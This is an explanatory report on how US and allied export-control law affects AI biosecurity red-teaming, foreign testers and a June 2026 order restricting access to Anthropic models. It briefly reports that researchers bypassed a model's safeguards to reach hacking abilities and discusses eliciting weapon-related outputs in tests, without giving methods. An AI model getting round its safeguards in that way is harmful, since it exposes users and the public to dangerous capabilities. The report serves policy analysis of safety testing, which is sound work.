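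Bloomfield and his colleagues warn that a company may respond to export rules by restricting its tests to US citizens. Export law does not require companies to exclude green card holders, so a company that does so loses experts for no legal benefit. It may also violate the US ban on citizenship discrimination in hiring, which protects most permanent residents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* state that the EAR do not regulate employment. A company may hire a foreign biologist without an export license and needs to apply for one only if it plans to show her controlled technology.

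For people with ties to several countries, the EAR, unlike the ITAR, counts only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The FAQs give the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the UK. BIS would treat a release to him as an export to the UK, even if he visited Germany or came to the United States. If a person's status is uncertain, BIS can look at family, professional and financial ties to decide which country the person is more closely connected to.

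The ITAR count every country where the person holds permanent residency or has ever held citizenship. Mississippi State University's guidance on foreign nationals treats a Canadian permanent resident born in France as both Canadian and French. Birthplace is only a clue, because the regulation refers to citizenship and people do not always acquire the citizenship of the country where they were born. To get an accurate answer, an employer has to ask about past citizenships.

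The State Department has proposed counting only a person's current citizenship and residency, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*. The department had concluded from experience that a release to someone should not automatically count as an export to a country where they were formerly a citizen or resident. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it also wanted to bring the ITAR closer to the EAR. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation still counted past citizenship in May 2025, so the change had not taken effect by then.

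A person's employer can also affect whether they may see the material. The FAQs describe an Indian researcher on sabbatical from an organization on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain goods and technology. Because he still works for that organization, BIS regards sharing technology with him as sharing it with his employer. An AI company that invites a visiting academic to join a red team should therefore check the academic's citizenship and whether their university is on the Entity List.

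### Working from abroad

A US citizen who opens a controlled file in London takes the information out of the United States, so the export rules apply even though she is a citizen. However, she can take most EAR-controlled information on pathogens to the UK without a license.

Under an ITAR exemption in eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, a US person may receive technical data abroad without a license if she works directly for a US employer and takes adequate precautions, such as encryption, a secure network connection and a device password. The exemption does not cover employees of foreign subsidiaries, even if they are US citizens. An American employed by a developer's London subsidiary may therefore need a license for a file that a visiting colleague from San Francisco can open without one. The exemption also excludes travel to countries under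 a US arms embargo, such as China.

A foreign employee of a US company can use the same exemption on a business trip, but only for data they are already authorized to see.

Sending a file to an overseas contractor is an ordinary export to the contractor's country, and there may be another export when the contractor's staff read it. *22 C.F.R. § 120.51* treats a release abroad to a citizen of a third country as a "deemed reexport" to all of that person's countries. Under a similar rule in the EAR, only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts. If a US developer sends EAR-controlled technology to a testing firm in Germany, and the firm assigns it to a freelancer from Singapore, the firm may need a license for Singapore even though the developer needed none for Germany.

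Under the ITAR, a foreign firm that already has authorization can sometimes share technical data with its own regular employees from other countries without further approval from DDTC. eCFR limits this to people the firm employs directly, so it is a poor fit for an evaluation company that recruits outside experts for a few days. A US developer should ask for the names and citizenships of everyone who will work on the test before sending anything.

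### Cloud storage and encryption

A company can store controlled information on foreign servers without exporting it if nobody there can read it. The EAR rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, and the ITAR equivalent is eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*. Both apply only to unclassified information with end-to-end encryption, meaning it stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient and no third party receives the means to decrypt it.

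The encryption must meet the US government standard FIPS 140-2 or its successor, or be comparably strong. For the ITAR, the National Law Review describes comparable strength as at least 128-bit security. The company also may not deliberately store the information in an embargoed country, although information that only passes through one on the internet does not count as stored there. Under the ITAR, the recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone authorized to receive the information.

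These rules suit backups and file transfers better than testing. A model cannot normally answer an encrypted prompt, and grading software has to read the answer to score it. If a cloud provider decrypts files to search or process them, the encryption does not meet the definition of end-to-end. A developer that runs its evaluation on computers in Ireland therefore needs to consider the export rules for Ireland, even if it encrypts the logs afterward.

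Encrypting a file doesn't authorize anyone to open it. Under the ITAR, using a password to decrypt technical data abroad is a release of that data. A foreign systems administrator may maintain a server that stores encrypted transcripts, but giving him the key requires the same authorization as giving him the transcripts.

### Sharing EAR-controlled information without a license

Until December 2023, the EAR required a license to send pathogen and toxin technology to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) removed the requirement for sending most of this technology to Australia Group members. In 2021, BIS had approved about 1,000 applications to send the relevant organisms, toxins, genetic elements and technology to member countries, and denied none. It concluded that such exports were low-risk because the other members run comparable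 licensing systems and enforce strict biosecurity standards.

The Australia Group includes Canada, the UK and all EU members, so the change resolved much of the EAR problem for the teams that Bloomfield and colleagues describe. Releasing controlled technology to a British biologist in Palo Alto is still a deemed export, but it usually does not need a license.

Ricin and saxitoxin, the two toxins listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, are an exception. Technology for producing them needs a BIS license for every country, including Canada. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a Canadian researcher who writes prompts to elicit ricin production methods, but ricin is one of the few toxins for which Canadian nationality would not remove the license requirement. Evaluation teams can avoid the exception by choosing a different toxin, if it would test the model equally well.

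Whether a license is required also depends on the recipient. The company must check US lists of restricted people and organizations, and may not proceed if it knows the recipient is working on a weapon.

Under the EAR, License Exception GOV also lets a company send certain controlled technology to a foreign government agency or an international organization that is working with the United States or an ally on biodefense or counterproliferation. The recipient must use the technology for official, noncommercial purposes. The exception might cover findings sent to a government laboratory, but not those sent to a private contractor helping a developer prepare a product launch.

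In other cases the company applies to BIS for a license, which can last several years and permit repeated transfers to the same people. A developer that works regularly with a Singaporean virologist therefore doesn't have to apply before every test. BIS may ask the applicant for a technology control plan, a written account of who will have access to the technology and how the company will protect it.

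### Authorization under the ITAR

The ITAR require authorization, usually a license called a DSP-5, for nearly every disclosure of technical data to a foreign person, wherever that person is. DDTC applies this requirement to conversations and phone calls as well as documents, so a team cannot avoid it by summarizing a transcript aloud.

Canada, the UK and Australia have broad ITAR exemptions for some military technology, but according to Bloomfield and colleagues, these exclude controlled information about biological agents. A British expert who could help assess a model's advice on weaponizing a pathogen therefore needs the same kind of authorization as an expert from a country with much weaker ties to the United States. DDTC can also issue multi-year authorizations that name the recipients and specify the data they may receive.

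An ITAR authorization generally covers only the items, uses and people described in the application. This is a serious difficulty for red teams because a developer can describe an existing answer key, but not an answer the model hasn't written yet. The developer could apply to cover a broad subject area, such as the modification of a named group of bacteria, and stop the session if the model's answers went outside it. DDTC might still hesitate to approve such an open-ended request.

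The ITAR have several narrower exemptions that could help particular testers.

- A US university may disclose unclassified technical data in the United States to its full-time foreign employees if they live in the country throughout their employment and are not nationals of an embargoed country. The university must also tell them in writing that they may not pass the data to other foreign persons. An AI company cannot use this exemption, so a university might lawfully show its French professor a file that the company could not show a French employee.
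- The Defense Department can request a disclosure in writing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, could not make the request itself because it belongs to the Commerce Department.
- A company may return technical data to the source from which it imported them. A British expert who wrote an answer key in London can have it back, but corrections added by a US grader would not clearly qualify.

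The last exemption could be important because developers often commission an answer key from one specialist and ask others to improve it. Keeping the original separate from later comments would make it easier to return it to its author without a license.

### Five colleagues and two documents

Suppose a US developer has two documents from the same evaluation. The EAR document is an unpublished guide to growing a listed bacterium. The ITAR document is a transcript in which the model explains how to modify that bacterium for use as a weapon. The table shows who may read each, assuming nobody involved appears on a restricted list or intends to build a weapon.

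| Reader | EAR-controlled document | ITAR-controlled document |
|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen with a US green card, in San Francisco | Yes. A permanent resident is a US person | Yes, for the same reason |
| UK citizen on a work visa, in San Francisco | Yes, without a license. This is a deemed export to the UK, an Australia Group member | Only with DDTC authorization. The UK exemption leaves out biological agents |
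| Canadian citizen on a work visa in New York, formerly a Chinese citizen | Yes, without a license. Canada is her most recent citizenship | Almost certainly not. The release also counts as an export to China, and DDTC normally refuses those |
| Singaporean freelancer in Berlin, without permanent residency in Germany | Only with a BIS license. Singapore is not an Australia Group member | Only with DDTC authorization that covers both Germany and Singapore |
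| US citizen employed by the US company, visiting London for two weeks | Yes, without a license. The UK is an Australia Group member | Yes, with proper security, under the exemption for employees abroad |

If the EAR document concerned ricin, the UK and Canadian citizens would need BIS licenses too, and the visitor in London would be safer waiting until she got home to open it. If the UK citizen received a green card, she could read both documents that same day.

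The Canadian's case shows how the ITAR can exclude someone whom the EAR allow to participate freely. A company might give her only the EAR-controlled parts of a mixed transcript, which is lawful if someone qualified has separated the passages correctly. But she would then be judging the model's advice without seeing the ITAR-controlled passages it led to.

### Penalties and liability

Civil liability is strict, so even an honest mistake can lead to a large fine. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the maximum civil penalty for an EAR violation at the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. The maximum civil penalty for an ITAR violation is more than $1.2 million. Willful violations of either set of regulations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The agencies can also bar a company from exporting.

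These maximums apply to each violation, and one message can cause several. If an engineer posts an ITAR-controlled transcript in a channel and six foreign colleagues read it, the government could treat that as six unauthorized exports. Agencies usually reduce the penalty for a company that promptly reports its own mistake and fixes the cause. The reduction is discretionary, so a safety team could not count on it, even with a sympathetic explanation.

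### Do licensing rules hold up safety tests?

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that export rules force developers to choose between delaying a release while they wait for a license, excluding foreign experts and getting a worse test, or risking breaking the law. One round of testing may need several authorizations from two agencies, because each foreign participant and each kind of information can raise a separate question. After the test, an engineer who has to repair a safeguard may need to read the transcript that exposed the failure, and that engineer may also be a foreign person.

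They recommend that BIS and DDTC first issue guidance confirming that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve US national security, explaining which licenses suit them, and committing the agencies to decide evaluation-related applications within a fixed time. The agencies would then create an EAR license exception and a matching ITAR exemption, so that approved organizations could work with foreign specialists without a license for each disclosure. To prevent abuse, the agencies could limit both to people from low-risk countries and require organizations to screen their staff, keep records for the government and submit to regular audits.

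The general authorizations that OpenAI requested in October 2025 would be broader. Lehane wanted them to cover AI safety work in CBRN and "other sensitive domains", which he did not name. Alternatively, BIS and DDTC could confirm that companies do not need authorization. Lehane mentioned "vetted personnel" but did not say who would vet them, which nationalities would qualify or what records a company would have to keep, so officials would have much less to enforce than under Bloomfield's version.

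The timing argument is strong for the ITAR, because getting a license can take a month or more, which is longer than SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra took. The EAR give the government up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, and some steps don't count toward the 90 days. A developer can avoid part of the wait by getting long-term authorizations for its regular experts before it has a model to test. Those authorizations don't help if the model turns out to be unexpectedly good at something that none of the approved experts understands.

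The argument is weaker for the EAR than it would have been before December 2023, because most of the foreign experts Bloomfield and colleagues have in mind can now see most EAR-controlled information on pathogens without a license. The remaining problems involve ricin and saxitoxin, experts from countries outside the Australia Group, and the effort of working out which regulations apply. Guidance might solve that last problem without a new exemption.

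Export rules may plausibly have delayed or weakened safety tests, but nobody has shown publicly how many. Neither OpenAI's letter nor Bloomfield and colleagues' article gives an example of a test that a developer postponed, narrowed or dropped. Bloomfield and colleagues reasonably treat OpenAI's complaint as a sign that the problem is real for developers, but OpenAI asked for lighter regulation in the same letter, so it had an interest in emphasizing the burden. A company that narrowed a test would have little reason to announce it, since that would reveal that it had released a model after weaker testing.

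The 1,000 approvals in 2021 show that BIS was willing to let these items go to allies, which supports removing the requirement. But this evidence is also inconclusive, because BIS did not count technology approvals separately from approvals for shipments of organisms and toxins, and the figure predates most of the AI evaluations at issue.

### The case for keeping the controls

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that possible liability under export controls for what a public model tells foreign users should make companies more careful to find out what their models can do. An exemption for testing would preserve that incentive as long as it did not also excuse publicly releasing a model that gives the same answers. BIS would need to state this limit explicitly, because OpenAI's phrase "AI safety work" is vague.

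Licensing also lets the government examine the recipient before the information leaves the company. A good answer key for a weaponization test would be valuable to a hostile state, and a company's background check cannot draw on classified intelligence about who works for whom. The objection is strongest for the ITAR document in the example and weakest for an ordinary EAR file going to the UK, where BIS has already decided that the risk is low. An exemption that covered allied nationals and excluded the most dangerous production details would answer much of the objection, though an expert may need to read exactly those details.

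General authorizations can be hard to use for the organizations that most need them. Brockmann and Héau (2025), in *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*, observe that many exporters, especially small and medium-sized ones, struggle to tell whether they qualify for an existing general license and to meet its reporting requirements. They often apply for individual licenses instead, which adds to the authorities' workload. A five-person evaluation nonprofit may not have lawyers, as OpenAI does, to interpret a general authorization for AI testing. A list of approved organizations, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, would at least let a small group check whether it was covered.

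Guaranteed response times would cost the government money. Brockmann and Héau report that in most countries export authorities' staff and technical resources have not kept up with demand, so companies wait longer and get less help with classification. If Congress or the agencies promised AI evaluators a decision in ten days without hiring more specialists, other applicants, including vaccine researchers, would probably wait longer.

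On balance, there is a convincing argument for an ITAR exemption that is limited to allied nationals and requires screening and record-keeping. The EAR mostly need clarification. A general authorization on OpenAI's terms would be harder to justify without evidence that narrower measures had failed.

### What US agencies have changed

Developers still have to work with the general rules. As of June 10, 2026, the ITAR's exemptions for technical data included none specific to AI evaluations. That month, the government also showed it was willing to use export controls against foreign access to AI models themselves.

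Testers cannot rely on the defense export rule proposed in autumn 2026 until the government issues it in final form. Until then, a company can prepare the paperwork but cannot share files that only the proposed rule would allow it to share.

### UK, EU and Australian rules

Because the EAR's chemical and biological entries mostly follow the Australia Group's lists, a British or French lawyer would recognize them. Brockmann and Héau stress that each member of the group enforces the lists through its own system and makes its own licensing decisions. For test teams, these systems differ most in how they treat a foreign colleague reading a file in the same office.

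The UK has no general deemed-export rule. Under the Export Control Order 2008, a company needs a license to send listed technology out of the country electronically. A phone call can count if the caller reads out a document or describes it in enough detail to serve the same purpose as sending it. But a London developer can normally show the same document to a Singaporean employee in London without an export license. The main exception is when the person sharing it knows, or the government has warned them, that it may be for use in a weapons of mass destruction program outside the UK.

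The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation also focuses on where information goes. A company in Paris can usually send listed technology to Berlin without a license, except for a short list of especially sensitive items. It needs authorization to send the technology to London or San Francisco, though a general authorization may cover a friendly destination, depending on the item. Sharing information with a foreign colleague inside the EU is not normally an export. However, the regulation restricts technical assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction, including help given to a visitor who lives outside the EU. Member states control military technology under their own laws.

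Australia's export rules have moved closer to those of the United States. Sanders (2024), in *Australia's defense export control regime and critical technologies*, writes that a 2018 review found the country's export laws unfit for purpose and ill-equipped to deal with technologies such as AI. In 2024, Parliament amended the Defence Trade Controls Act to make it an offense, enforceable from March 2025, to supply listed technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. There are exceptions for people from the UK, the United States and a list of other friendly countries, so a Sydney laboratory could generally share a listed file with a Canadian employee but might need a permit for a Singaporean one.

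A US developer could reduce its deemed-export problem by having a British team in London write and grade a test without US technical input. US rules generally would not cover a document the team created entirely from its own knowledge, but they would apply as soon as the US office downloaded a copy. They also continue to apply to US-origin information after it leaves the country. The London team could therefore show its own answer key to a Singaporean colleague, but it would have to check US law before showing him a controlled transcript sent from California.

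## Can access to the model itself be export-controlled?

The US government has restricted access to an AI model under export law once, in June 2026, and no court appears to have decided whether it had the power to do so. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a license before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models, even if that person was an Anthropic employee working in the United States. The ordinary export rules depend on what a test file contains, but an order like this one bars foreign testers from using the model without a license, even for a harmless test.

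### Weights, outputs and remote access

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy outside the developer's control. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights to fit export law most clearly because they are the technology itself. But people who use a hosted model never receive its weights, so a control on weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign engineers. Rozenshtein points out that these may include the researchers needed to fix a dangerous flaw.

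Some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology, but sharing those answers is different from giving someone remote access, which is the ability to send prompts to a model that runs on someone else's computers. A foreign tester with remote access may never see a controlled answer, and a US tester can email one abroad without giving anyone access to the model.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended export controls to model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and declined to enforce it. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the rule did not specify whether a model, as distinct from its weights, counts as technology.

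BIS had been more lenient about remote access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using cloud software from abroad is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the Anthropic dispute began. A British evaluator could therefore prompt a US-hosted model without a license, although some of the answers might need one.

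### The June 2026 order

Anthropic announced both models on June 9. It offered Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, to the general public. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter. BIS can use such letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a license for particular exports. News Times (2026) reported that the letter covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

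Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter reportedly followed a warning from another US company, which press reports identified as Amazon, that researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and reached its hacking abilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the result as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the technique had found a few minor software flaws, all previously known, which other public models could find without a bypass. There is too little public evidence to show who was right.

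US citizens and permanent residents could still lawfully use both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for all users, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. Some companies kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

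A second letter, dated June 26, lifted the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. It also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that every approved organization was American. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and did not exempt foreign governments or independent foreign contractors.

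On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk of diversion. Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Fortune (2026), the company also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models for weaknesses before release.

### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

The June 12 letter relied partly on section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The same section requires an interagency process and public notice before the government identifies such a technology. Four House members from both parties asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed that process and on what basis it could skip it.

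BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House hearing in July that the order had no interagency review and did not need one, because is-informed letters don't require the sign-off that license applications do (S&P Global, 2026). His answer describes how BIS normally uses these letters, but it doesn't explain why the department could rely on section 4817 without following its steps.

Mayer Brown raises a more basic problem with this ground. Under the act, technology must be necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one.

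The department also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will get them. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the section against every foreign person. The government could reply that a Chinese agent can open an account from any country. That is a fair reason to restrict anonymous customers, but a poor reason to exclude a Canadian engineer whose employer has already checked her passport.

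Both grounds also depend on treating access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't. Inside the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. Someone who prompts Fable sees its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. The EAR also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

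Supporters of the order could point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. If answers can transfer a model's abilities, heavy use resembles a release of the technology. The Harvard essay rejects this argument by analogy with object code, since BIS does not treat the mere possibility of laborious copying as a release. The analogy is imperfect because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing a program. Still, distillation would justify limits on bulk use more readily than a ban on a red teamer who sends a few hundred prompts.

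The essay is less persuasive when it suggests that Anthropic could rely on the EAR's exclusion for published software. Many people could use Fable, but nobody outside the company could copy it or pass it on. It is hard to argue both that users never receive the model and that Anthropic has published it to them.

The order's legal basis was probably strongest for foreign employees who could handle the weights directly, and it was weakest for people who only sent prompts, a group that would include most outside testers.

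### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, a US litigation software company, sued on June 23 in the federal court in Washington. It had built its platform around Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. It also claimed that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which the separate law on economic sanctions protects from government restriction.

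The court does not appear to have ruled in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, so a judge might find that nothing remains to decide. Legion could answer that the department may issue a similar order at any time. Kessler's testimony would support that argument, because he told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the government before releasing a model.

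Congress may settle the question by changing the law. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 to 22 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as exports of them. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today. The Senate sponsors' announcement, Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), acknowledges that current law does not explicitly address remote access. This evidence helps Legion but is not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

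The House bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to reach a controlled item from somewhere other than the item's physical location. A literal reading could cover a foreign employee in California who prompts a model on a server in Virginia. The sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips through the cloud, but BIS would decide which items to restrict. The Senate version is narrower. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticizes its definition of cloud infrastructure as too limited, so that version might not cover a hosted model at all. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave the bill a meaningful chance of becoming law, but the Senate had not voted on it by July 30.

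### Which testers lost access?

| Testers | License needed for Mythos 5 | License needed for Fable 5 | Access in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign employees | June 12 to 26 | June 12 to 30 | Anthropic confirmed that the order covered them |
| Independent foreign contractors | June 12 to 30 | June 12 to 30 | Anthropic cut off all users, and restored access on July 1 |
| UK AISI | June 12 to 30 | June 12 to 30 | No public account of whether it was using either model when the order arrived |

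Foreign specialists employed by approved US organizations could use Mythos 5 again on June 26. This probably helped few evaluators, because Anthropic described the approved organizations as ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and small testing nonprofits do not seem to fit that description.

UK AISI had already helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so the order came too late to disrupt that work. The institute also published findings on Mythos 5 over the summer, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Any interruption in June was therefore temporary. The disruption was greater for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had invited ENISA to use Mythos, then told it after the order that it would not get access. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, more than two months after the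 order ended, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

While the order was in force, an American employee could arguably have run the prompts and sent ordinary answers to a foreign colleague, because the letter restricted the models and did not mention outputs. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a deemed export could also occur if foreign staff used a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents. Many evaluations use one model to grade another, so a French engineer who ran an automated test with Fable as the grader might have needed a license even if she never opened Fable herself.

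The episode may also make companies more cautious about sharing test results. A jailbreak report normally helps the developer repair its safeguards, but this one apparently contributed to a worldwide shutdown. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order, saying it rested on the government's own risk assessment. He named CAISI as the Commerce Department body that assesses models, so developers that give it early access now have to consider that its findings could lead to an export restriction. Anthropic's plan for a common industry scale of jailbreak severity could reduce the risk that officials and developers again disagree completely about how serious a finding is.

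UK AISI's clearest loss of access came later and did not involve a license requirement. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting the institute test it first, although it had given similar US organizations access. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that OpenAI might also withhold models, and that the White House had asked for US officials to test them before the British. By October 11 the White House was reversing its decision to block British testing, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

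An informal request like this can be harder to deal with than an export order. A company can apply for a license or challenge a license requirement in court, as Legion did, but it has no application to file when officials ask it to keep a foreign government waiting.

### If the concern were chemical or biological

The government's stated concern in June was hacking, but it would have a stronger legal case for a similar order over chemical or biological weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce may privately require a license for activity that could involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used this power fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, so it would not need to stretch a rule about military intelligence.

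The department could also name the controlled items, because the Commerce Control List already includes pathogens and toxins. It might avoid the argument over whether access is an export by using section 744.6, which bans support for weapons work. It would still have to connect the developer's service to such work. It might be able to do that for a suspicious customer, but a ban on all foreign users would also cover vaccine researchers and hospital staff with no connection to a weapon.

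Such an order could damage testing more than the June one did, because many leading biosecurity experts are foreign. A British biologist in California who needs no license for most pathogen files could not ask the model anything, even the questions in a harmless proxy test. US colleagues could type her questions for her if lawyers decided this wasn't indirect access, but she would be much less free to follow up on a surprising answer.

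The June 26 exemptions suggest that Commerce could limit the damage by attaching a list of approved testers to the original order, including UK AISI and named specialists from Australia Group countries, instead of adding exemptions two weeks later. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary classification with technical thresholds for the models it is concerned about. A developer could then see in advance that a model was likely to be covered, and apply for its foreign testers' licenses before the evaluation began. Kessler told the House committee that he expects more rules on frontier model releases, but does not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

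## How does a team decide whether to run, redesign or drop a test?

A team can run a test as designed if no criminal law forbids it and everyone who needs the results may lawfully see them. If either condition fails, the team should look for a safer design before it applies for a license, because waiting for one could take longer than the test. The team should drop the test if no lawful version would change what the developer does with the model.

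### The decision in eight steps

No single published guide appears to cover the whole decision, but several cover parts of it. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that includes CAISI, asked for comments by March 31, 2026 on draft advice about automated tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes three stages in the draft: define the objectives and choose a test, run it, then analyze and report the results. For child safety tests, where the law limits what a team can do, Tech Coalition wants experts, including lawyers, to help decide which risks the team can test directly and which need a lawful proxy.

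There appears to be no comparable guide for the export-control steps in the table, which follow from the regulations. The order of the eight steps is a synthesis, not an official procedure.

| Step | What the team settles | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question | What the test must establish, and which decision depends on it | NIST and Tech Coalition |
| 2. Predict the material | What prompts, answer keys, outputs and notes a successful test would create | Synthesis |
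| 3. Check criminal law | Whether making, keeping, viewing or sending any of it is an offense | Tech Coalition for child safety; the statutes for weapons and terrorism |
| 4. Classify the information | Whether the EAR, the ITAR or neither applies to each file | Export regulations |
| 5. List the readers | Who must see each file, with their citizenships and locations | Export regulations |
| 6. Look for a less restricted design | Whether a lawful proxy would answer the question | Tech Coalition, and proxies that developers already use |
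| 7. Get authorization or drop the test | Whether permission would arrive in time to be useful | Export regulations; the rule for dropping a test is a synthesis |
| 8. Set stop rules and keep records | What ends a session, and what the team writes down | Tech Coalition for reporting and documentation; otherwise a synthesis |

It is better to test whether the model gives a beginner more useful advice on making a biological weapon than a web search does, by a margin that would make the developer tighten its safeguards. Whether the model can help at all is too vague a question to score. The developer should fix the margin in advance and explain its scale. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies and could not work out one of Anthropic's thresholds. It seemed to be five times a baseline of 25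 percent, or 125 percent, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100.

When predicting what material a test will produce, the team should assume that the model will succeed at the task. Testers who expect refusals may plan only for harmless output and then have no lawful place to store a detailed answer.

The team checks criminal law before export law because no export license can excuse a crime such as making CSAM. There is also little point in working out the export classification of a file that the team is not allowed to create.

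Companies often sort readers by how far they trust them. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of advanced AI developers, proposes dividing the results of biological tests this way. The public could usually see the research question, the general method and the main findings. Trusted experts could also see detailed threat scenarios and methods. Only those who need them to reduce the risk, such as the developer and government agencies, would see private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model. A trusted expert may still be a foreign person who needs a license, so a team has to check both trust and legal permission for each reader. The forum also warns that a test's result can move information into a more restricted tier, so the list of approved readers may need to change after the test.

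A redesigned test must go through the earlier checks again, because a new question can produce new material. If no redesign works, the team can apply for authorization or drop the test. If the team drops it, the developer should record that the ability is unmeasured and choose safeguards as if the model might have it.

Stop rules set out in advance what ends a session, and some cover unexpected material. Tech Coalition recommends setting up reporting procedures before a child safety test starts, in case it produces illegal content by accident. It also has a standard template for reporting AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC, including images from red teaming. The template identifies the image as coming from a test, with no typical suspect or victim, which should help investigators sort the reports. For export-controlled information, a sensible equivalent is to lock the transcript and tell nobody what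 it contains until a qualified person has classified it.

Teams also need a rule for stopping when they have enough evidence. Each harmful output adds to the dangerous material they hold, but a test that ends after the first one cannot show how often the model fails. Tech Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs mean something very different in 1,000 attempts than in 10 million. Fixing the number of attempts beforehand gives a usable failure rate and limits how much dangerous material the team creates.

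### Four redesigns for chemical and biological tests

| Redesign | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless organism in place of a dangerous one | General skill in biological design or laboratory work | Knowledge specific to the dangerous organism |
| Questions on adjacent skills | Knowledge and troubleshooting close to the dangerous task | Whether the model can combine the steps |
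| Multiple choice in place of a full protocol | Whether the model can recognize a correct answer | Whether it could, or would, write usable instructions |
| Scoring that hides the output from staff | Whatever the underlying test measures, with fewer readers | Errors that only a human expert would notice |

Developers already use harmless organisms in tests. Bloomfield and colleagues cite Anthropic's description of tests that ask a model to engineer one as a stand-in for inventing a new biological threat. Such a test is easier to share because it leaves out the EAR-controlled know-how specific to a listed organism, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the model has that know-how. It also doesn't test the safeguards properly, since a filter that blocks requests about a dangerous virus would not be expected to block the same requests about a harmless one.

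Tests of adjacent skills can be less realistic than they look. In one part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests by the research organization FutureHouse, the model has to find errors that question writers inserted into public laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg object that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. A failed experiment would make a better test question, because an attacker cannot look up what went wrong in their own laboratory.

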